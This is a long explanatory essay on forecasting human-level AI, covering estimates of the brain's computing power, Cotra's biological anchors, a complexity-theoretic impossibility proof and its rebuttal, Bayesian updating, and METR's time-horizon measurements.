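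The number of FLOP per spike is more a matter of judgement. If all that matters is that a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, one addition is enough. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to track how the effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

The last row makes the largest difference. If a simulation updates every synapse a thousand times a second, nearly all its computation goes to synapses that no spike has reached. These updates account for a factor of 1,000 in the gap between the simple estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4. The remaining factor of ten arises because they assume ten times as many synapses. How often to update synapses is partly a programming choice. The IBM team, for example, updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when a spike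 arrived. But if synapses change between spikes in ways that affect behaviour, a simulation may have to compute those changes too.

The synapse calculation also leaves out the work of determining when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, this would take about:

- 10¹³ FLOP/s with the very simple units that many artificial neural networks use, updated 100 times a second.
- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a model by Eugene Izhikevich that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond.
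- 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take 1,200 FLOP per millisecond.

Izhikevich's model takes about a ninetieth as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. By Izhikevich's own count, it reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing, while the equations reproduce 19. His model doesn't represent the physical processes that cause a neuron to fire, so this is some evidence that a simulation can copy a neuron's behavior without copying the mechanism behind it, at least when the model leaves out the neuron's branches.

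### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks.

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts, as in the synapse calculation. After allowing for firing and learning, he gets a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he finds plausible. Many earlier writers had reached similar numbers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them multiplied the number of synapses by spike rates and would share any error in that approach.

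The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and machines may not fully replicate what the retina does.

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling on the computation a simulation needs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Sandberg's 2016 figure, which Carlsmith cites, is more than twice as high because it uses too small a value for the energy per bit.) If every operation that a simulation has to copy requires the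 brain to erase at least one bit, the simulation needs at most that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight. One reason for doubt is that some chemical processes may take little energy in a brain but many operations to simulate on a digital computer.

The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move between their parts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, used it to estimate the brain's computing power at between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that brains and computers have a similar ratio of computing to communication, an assumption the group says it did not investigate. Carlsmith did not check estimates of this kind.

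Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Someone could accept both estimates and still see a 40% chance that the requirement is between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. The most expensive machine in that range would cost a million times as much as the cheapest.

Carlsmith also says that he is estimating what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building another. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer. High estimates of the brain's requirements are therefore weak evidence against human-level AI.

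His figures also assume enough memory to keep the processors busy. Izhikevich once ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

Some of the experts' disagreement was about the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the complexity of living cells and asked for evidence that anyone could safely leave it out. Too little was known about what most neural circuits do for either group to satisfy the other. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster has to bet on the answer anyway, whichever starting point is better for research. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

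### One neuron and a deep network

The best evidence in his report for a much higher figure is a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random input patterns to a detailed computer model of one kind of neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its response millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each.

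The network's predictions explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.9911. This means that if we pick at random one millisecond with a spike and one without, there is about a 99% chance that the network assigned a higher spike probability to the first. Since the neuron is silent in most milliseconds, the network could still predict many spikes that don't occur.

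Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a neuron's response to an input depend on its voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the large network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is two million times the simple estimate and would require $200 billion worth of V100 chips.

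A brain simulation may not need so much computation, for several reasons. The researchers say that a smaller network might work as well. They also tried to match the exact voltage and the timing of each spike, and a simulation might not need either to perform a person's tasks. Finally, something can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

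The study suggests that a neuron is much more complicated than one unit of an artificial network, but also that a simulation can omit most of the detail in a standard biological model. In an earlier version of the preprint, the researchers reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. Because the network imitated a model, neither conclusion is certain for living cells.

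Other researchers have approximated neurons with simpler models. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues accounted for 94% of the variance in a detailed neuron model with a two-layer network, and 82% with a single layer. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed model with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one simple transformation to the total. These studies used different neurons, inputs and standards of success, so they do not refute Beniaguev's result, but they suggest that it is a poor basis by itself for a whole-brain estimate.

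The shape of neurons may also limit the computation a simulation needs. Most inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body, and each branch can transform its inputs before passing on the result. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that these transformations add little computation, because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a transformation takes 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Ten branches with 100 inputs each raise this to 1,120, and even a separate branch for every input raises it only to 12,010.

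This argument is weaker when the compute estimate includes only spikes. At one spike per input per second, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to add. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would take about 1,000 FLOP each time, so the branches would account for nearly all of the computation. A forecaster who relies on the synapse calculation therefore has to assume either that the branches matter little or that the simulation rarely needs to update them.

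Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn this, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn the task.

Some circuits tolerate a lot of imprecision. In the stomach of crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms, so a simulation of the circuit would not have to get every number right. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between rhythms, and that most computer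 models can't reproduce this. The details a simulation can omit therefore depend on which behaviour it has to match.

### Worms, flies and a human cerebellum

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Stephen Larson, who works on the worm simulation project OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that no model reproduced even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

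The main obstacle is a lack of knowledge about how the worm's neurons behave, not a lack of computing power. Even if every neuron needed a network as large as Beniaguev's, simulating the whole worm would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 6% of one V100's capacity. A map of connections, or connectome, shows which neurons are linked but doesn't by itself show how each one responds to its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the hardest problem in emulation to be working out such properties from images of brain tissue.

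Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe progress towards detailed emulation of the human brain as modest, and say that such emulations may be decades away if they ever arrive. They report that researchers had simulated a nematode's whole brain, but do not say how much of the worm's behaviour the simulation reproduced.

For flies, Bradley and Saad cite a connectome of the central brain, a map of about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synaptic connections that does not produce behaviour. For mice, Google researchers and their collaborators were trying to map the hippocampus, which has about a million neurons, or 1% of the mouse brain's total. Bradley and Saad say the mouse brain has 0.01% as many neurons as the human brain, but the figure is about 0.1%, since a mouse has 100 million neurons and a human has 86 billion.

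The largest simulation they describe in detail is of a human-scale cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate about 68 billion neurons, most of the number in a human brain. The model reproduced the cerebellum's activity at rest, and each simulated second took ten minutes to run. It had only 5.4 trillion synapses, at most about 5% of the number in a human brain. A simulation with close to the human number of neurons can therefore still have far too few synapses, which account for most of the computing resources needed in many estimates.

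By Sandberg and Bostrom's standards, none of these projects had clearly emulated a brain. They call an emulation "functional" if it produces a substantial range of a brain's basic activity, such as both sleeping and waking patterns. Their more demanding standard, species-generic emulation, is the one that matters for human-level AI. It requires the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Bradley and Saad's survey dates from July 2024, so later work may have gone further. But a forecaster can learn little from the announcement of a larger simulation unless it also describes what the simulated animal can do.

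### The level as a premise

At 2020 prices, a laboratory with a billion dollars could buy about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is enough to simulate spiking neurons (level 4) in real time, even at the corrected figure, but also tracking the voltages inside each neuron would take at least 100 times as much computing power. A forecaster who is certain that brains can be simulated, but sees only a 60% chance that level 4 is detailed enough, should see at most a 60% chance that this budget is enough.

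Most of the substance of the cost reading comes from this choice of level. The choice assumes an empirical claim about which parts of the brain matter for intelligent behaviour, and that claim could easily be wrong. Someone who says that the brain is a computer and then quotes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has added the much more controversial premise that a few operations can summarise everything smaller than a spike or a synapse.

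Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing such premises by simulating the same system at two levels of detail and comparing its behavior. If the less detailed version behaves the same way, the extra detail was unnecessary. The worm is a good first test because researchers could run even a very detailed simulation of it and compare the results with the living animal.

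## How do forecasts get from a brain that computes to a date?

By 2020 a supercomputer in Japan could perform about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain. It was not a human-level AI, because nobody had a suitable program for it to run. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that developers now find programs by training them, which means adjusting a program's internal numbers, or parameters, until it does well on examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on the kind of machine that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

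If the brain computes, a program equivalent to it may exist, but that doesn't mean anyone can find it. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the computing power needed to run such a program and the resources needed to find one.

### A proof that the search is hopeless

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim about how hard it is to find the program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they grant that cognition is a form of computation, but claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI is infeasible in practice.

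They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Situations are strings of up to n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. Ingenia wants a program, A, that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies:

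Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If two of eight possible actions are human-like, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeds 26% of the time might be good enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in five ways:

- She can sample behaviour at random and without bias.
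- Her data contain no errors.
- She can use any method, including methods nobody has invented yet.
- She needs only a small chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.
- A suitable program definitely exists.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample inputs, each with a one-digit output, and is told that either a short, efficient program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a tractable method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

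The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the outputs as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

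This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, so Ingenia can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look impressive but will behave unlike a person in a vast number of situations. They also think building human cognition one ability at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could tractably make the parts and put them together, they would have a tractable method for the whole.

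In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a 2026 Radboud University article, van Rooij makes the stronger claim that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition. The theorem doesn't support "never", because an intractable problem can still be solvable given enough time.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is about the wrong data. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that an efficient program could imitate. Step 2 therefore works only if Ingenia's method can learn from all such sources, but she only needs a method that can learn from people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. A method might exploit this structure and still fail on the output of a cryptographic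 function designed to be hard to reverse.

He illustrates the error with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and the proof implies that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter than a certain average, which is easy.

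Neural networks could learn the photographs partly because of their inductive biases, which are tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others. No learner is the best at every possible problem, but one with suitable biases can do very well on a particular problem. Guerzhoy thinks a successful proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with the possibility that some learner has the right biases for human behaviour.

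Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes functions nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down their working and the data include it, the learning task may become much easier. If the data omit it, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but no employer would expect a person to do that either.

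This reply defeats the proof. Although the proof grants Ingenia perfect data, it still requires her method to learn from sources that are nothing like people. Children learn human-like behaviour from limited experience, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases, although evolution took a very long time to produce it. But Guerzhoy does not claim to show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and the success of image recognition doesn't show it.

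Even a corrected proof would be difficult to convert into a date. Intractability means that the number of steps grows too fast as situations get larger, which doesn't imply that the number is large at any particular size. A method that took 1.001ⁿ steps would be intractable, but for n = 10,000 it would need only about 22,000 steps.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Allen

Early brain-based forecasts focused on the cost of running the program. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the figure Carlsmith attributes to him. He wrote that, if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The price would have to halve every 18 months to fall 10,000-fold in those 20 years.

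Readers disagree about whether this was a forecast of AI or only of hardware. They argued about it in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks forecasts of this kind don't work. One commenter cited the book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a prediction of intelligent machines by 2028. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent power in 40 years, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. The writer Gwern Branwen thinks Moravec considered cheap hardware a prerequisite for serious research.

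Moravec's hardware forecast did well. At the 2020 price of a V100 chip, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, matching Moravec's figure ten years before his deadline for personal computers. This counts only the chip, but most of the improvement had to come from chips. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2020, so anyone using Moravec's calculation to date its arrival also needed to know how long the research would take.

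The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated hardware trends further. In 2005 he predicted human-level machines by 2029 and a singularity, in which machine intelligence far exceeds ours and transforms civilisation, by 2045. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, objected that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he considered three ways to get the software by 2045:

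- **Understanding the brain in detail.** Allen thought neuroscience was advancing too slowly and irregularly, and that each discovery revealed a more complicated level to explain.
- **Duplicating a brain.** Even a good scan would not be enough without knowledge of how the parts behave, which is also the main obstacle to simulating the worm *C. elegans*.
- **Building something equivalent from scratch.** He thought AI research was far from this and was not speeding up enough to get there.

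Allen was right that cheap hardware does not by itself produce the software, but AI Impacts points out that his evidence was only qualitative. Even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, we still don't know whether the work will take 30 years or 300.

Training has also made the contrast between hardware and software less sharp than Allen assumed. OpenAI's engineers did not have to understand the brain or write down the rules GPT-3 follows in order to make it. They wrote a fairly short training program, and a very large computer did most of the searching. If human-level AI can be found this way, part of the software's cost is a hardware cost, which a forecaster can try to estimate.

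### Cotra's method

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed attempt in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so it doesn't match human-level AI exactly, though Astral Codex Ten suggests that such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

Cotra starts by estimating how much computation the program would need to run. She multiplies Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by ten, giving 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because a comparison of human designs with evolved ones suggested that AI would use computation somewhat less efficiently than the brain.

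She then estimates how much computation training would take, and her main method is based on neural networks. She assumes that a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Larger networks need more training data, and she uses past results to estimate how much more. The total also depends on the task's horizon, which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether an action was good. This might be a second for playing a slot machine and ten years for founding a company. Cotra uses a short, a medium and a long horizon, and training takes a thousand times as much computation at each step up.

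She also uses three anchors that depend more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure of 10⁵ FLOP/s comes from treating the average animal as a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, Cotra treats the human genome as a program with about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters and a long horizon. She reasons that evolution searched among compact genomes that can grow into brains, not among all possible brains, and that engineers might be able to do something similar.

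| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90%, so the other 10% of the probability does not depend on any anchor.

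The third step is to work out when someone will be able to pay. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10¹⁶, far more than the annual output of the world economy. Cotra expects three trends to close the gap:

- **Better algorithms.** Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra assumes a slower rate for human-level AI, a halving every two to three years.
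- **Cheaper computing.** She assumes that the price halves every 2.5 years, although it had recently been taking three or four.
- **Bigger budgets.** She expects the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that the figure doubles every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of a country's GDP.

In a simplified version of her calculation, a training run of 10³³ FLOP initially costs $10¹⁶. If algorithmic efficiency and computation per dollar both double every 2.5 years, each improves 2⁸, or 256-fold, by 2040, and the cost falls to about $150 billion. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, which is enough to pay for the run.

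Cotra's full model gives each anchor a wide range of values. It puts a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

The method assumes that an artificial network with roughly the brain's computing power could learn to do what a brain does. This is a substantive claim about artificial networks that does not follow from the claim that the brain computes. The assumption could be true even if the brain did not compute at all.

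### How far does each estimate move the date?

If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold about every 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43). Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, puts the lifetime anchor between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. That spread of four factors of ten moves the forecast date by about six years. Switching from a lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP to an evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP adds 17 factors of ten and delays the date by about 24 years.

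The brain estimate matters more for the neural network anchors, because a larger network also needs more data. If the data must grow in proportion to the network, raising the estimate 10,000-fold in FLOP/s requires 10⁸ times as much training computation and makes the date about 11 years later. The human brain estimate does not matter for the evolution anchor, because nearly all the animals in that calculation are worms.

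The 24-year figure is too short for the evolution anchor, because fivefold growth could not last that long. At 2020 prices, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost $10²⁴. Even if the price halved every 2.5 years for 24 years, it would still cost more than ten million times the world's annual economic output. Training runs have grown so fast partly because companies have spent more on them, and at some point budgets must stop growing faster than the economy. The next table gives the delays at slower rates of growth.

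| What keeps improving | Years per factor of ten | Brain range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Lifetime to evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation grows fivefold a year | 1.4 | 6 years | 24 years |
| Prices and algorithms each improve twofold every 2.5 years, with a fixed budget | 4.2 | 17 years | 71 years |
| Only prices improve, twofold every 2.5 years | 8.3 | 33 years | 141 years |

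In every row, the choice between these two anchors moves the date about four times as much as Carlsmith's full range does. The choice depends on how much of evolution's work engineers have to repeat, which nobody can learn by counting synapses or by deciding whether to call the brain a computer.

Cotra's overall result is less sensitive than this comparison suggests, partly because she spreads her weights over several anchors. Scott Alexander tested it for Astral Codex Ten by changing many inputs at once. He gave the lifetime anchor 20% of the weight and the long-horizon network none, cut the maximum budget to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, slower falls in computing prices, and faster improvement in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Someone who was sure of one anchor, however, would get a very different date.

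### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the only one that training runs have clearly passed. GPT-3 came close to it in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 20 times the anchor. It estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the anchor would be even if the brain performed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

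GPT-4 was not a human-level AI, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with OpenAI's methods. The likely reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that people aren't blank slates. A baby's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation needed to find that structure.

But these training runs did not test what would happen if someone trained a brain-sized network on a human childhood, because developers used a similar amount of computation to train much smaller networks on much more text. GPT-3 had about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as Cotra's brain-sized network, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who heard three words a second for 20 years, day and night, would hear about 2 billion words.

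Passing the anchor is therefore evidence against the view that human-level AI would appear as soon as computers could supply 10²⁴ FLOP. It has little effect on Cotra's forecast, because she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight. If a forecaster dropped the anchor and scaled up the other weights in proportion, the weight on the medium-horizon network would rise from 30% to just under 32%.

### Do brains and machines use computation too differently?

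Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach because he thinks biological and artificial systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost useless for estimating how much the other needs. He argues that, similarly, nobody could have predicted the arrival of AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example in which a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon.

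If Yudkowsky's objection is right, a forecaster should give the biological estimates little weight and spread the probability more widely, towards both earlier and later dates. The objection is not a reason to expect AI later, and Yudkowsky himself expects it sooner than Cotra does.

Carl Shulman replied in the comments that computation deserves the most attention in a forecast because it has changed the most. It has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI research has grown by only a few. More computation also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, was unconvinced and asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple scripts, compete with GPT-3.

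Paul Christiano offered some evidence from computer chess. Someone could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing by using a modern chess program, or with less than a thousandth by running the old program on modern hardware. By that measure, hardware had improved far more than software. But software seems much more important for playing as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs could not make good use of so much computing power.

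The chess results support part of each position. Shulman is right that growth in computation is a useful guide to progress, but in chess it was useful only because programmers kept finding algorithms that could exploit it. We can't infer from the brain's FLOP/s whether AI researchers will keep doing that. We also don't know which algorithm they will be using when they reach the human level. Cotra assumes in the neural network anchors that this algorithm will need about as much computation as a scaled-up 2020 network.

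Kosoy suggested that biological anchors might still work as upper limits. If researchers can find algorithms at least as good as the brain's, they should need no more computation than the brain does. The evolution anchor also makes more sense as an upper limit than as an estimate of the computation likely to be needed. That limit holds only if engineers could reproduce evolution's search, including an environment that rewards intelligence, and if our own evolution was not extraordinarily lucky.

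### Is the brain's complexity a reason to expect a long wait?

Many people infer that human-level AI must be far away because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo argues that this is very weak evidence, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs whether or not a simple, wasteful one would work. He thinks our brains would look the same even if engineers needed only a simple network ten times the size of the brain to build human-level AI.

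The brain's complexity is evidence that AI is hard to build only if a complex brain is more likely when AI is hard than when it is easy. Suppose a forecaster thinks hard and easy are equally likely, and expects a complex brain with 99% probability if AI is hard and 95% if it is easy. Learning that the brain is complex then lowers the probability that AI is easy only from 50% to about 49%.

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. In the 1890s, a sceptic could have listed many things engineers did not understand about birds, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping or keep their balance in the air. But people built aeroplanes around the time engines matched bird muscles in power for their weight. Kokotajlo considers this only weak evidence about AI, since flight is a single case and nobody knows whether it is typical. To find out, someone would have to look at many inventions with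 a natural counterpart, including those where matching one quantity was not enough.

He allows that a better argument from the brain is possible, but it would have to identify a particular ability of the brain, show that human-level AI needs it, and show that engineers won't be able to provide it soon after they have enough computation. Learning from little data is one of the best candidates, because people seem to need far fewer examples than neural networks do. But a machine that learns inefficiently may still reach the human level if its developers can give it more data and computation. If a network needed 100 times as much training computation as a more efficient learner, and training runs grew fivefold a year, the inefficiency would delay human-level AI by about three years. The delay would be much longer if developers ran out of suitable data, or if some jobs had to be learned from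 a handful of examples and nobody could produce more.

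## How far should the claim move a forecast made today?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new information should change a forecast. Let D be the claim that human-level AI will exist by 2040, and let E be something a forecaster has just learned. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of D after learning E = odds of D before × P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable E would be if human-level AI arrived by 2040 with how probable E would be if it didn't.

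Suppose a forecaster gives D a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The mapping reading of "the brain is a computer" is true whether human-level AI arrives in 2030, in 2300 or never, so both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 3.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how many other objects the claim is true of. So a proof that digital computers can simulate every physical system, including stomachs, should still raise the odds of D for a forecaster who had doubted that they could.

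### A worked example

Let S be the claim that copying a brain's spikes and synapses is enough to reproduce its intelligent behaviour. This is level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, and it could easily be false. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that human-level AI by 2040 has a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.2 if S is false. Someone who gives S a probability of 0.9 should then forecast:

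0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

If this person becomes certain of S, their forecast rises from 0.56 to 0.60. Someone who gives S a probability of only 0.3 starts at 0.32 and also ends at 0.60.

| Probability of S | Forecast for 2040 | Forecast if S turns out true | Forecast if S turns out false | Likelihood ratio of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
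| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

So a proof of S would mainly change the forecasts of people who doubt it, and a refutation those of people who believe it. A refutation would lower the first forecaster's estimate by 36 percentage points but the third's by only 12.

In practice nobody proves such a claim outright. Suppose an experiment's result is twice as likely if S is true as if S is false. The believer's confidence in S rises from 0.9 to about 0.95, which raises their forecast by two percentage points. The doubter's rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, which raises their forecast by six or seven points. Most arguments about whether the brain is a computer are weaker evidence than this.

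### Who could learn something from a weak reading?

The best defence of the weak readings is that they should move the forecasts of people who doubt that human-level AI is possible in principle. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that human intelligence requires an immaterial soul, which would rule out human-level AI, and a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 if it doesn't. Their overall forecast for 2040 is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. If they come to accept that the brain is made entirely of law-governed parts, their forecast should rise to 40%.

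This person would learn something from the machine reading, but not about timing. The probability of every year would rise by the same proportion, so the ratio between the probabilities of 2035 and 2135 would not change. Harris's talk makes most sense as an argument for someone like this.

The mapping and information readings can't be defended in the same way. If a soul steered the brain, people could still pair the brain's states with those of an automaton, and activity in the visual system would still vary with the light reaching the eye. The machine reading is also no objection to the arguments of Penrose or of Landgrebe and Smith, who already accept that brains are physical.

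### How METR measures progress

Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon now rely mostly on measurements of AI systems. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the system is predicted to complete with 50% probability. To estimate this, METR pays experts to attempt a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the experts' times.

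A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do everything a person can do in two hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The experts are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

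Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take, so a trend in longer horizons is easier to interpret.

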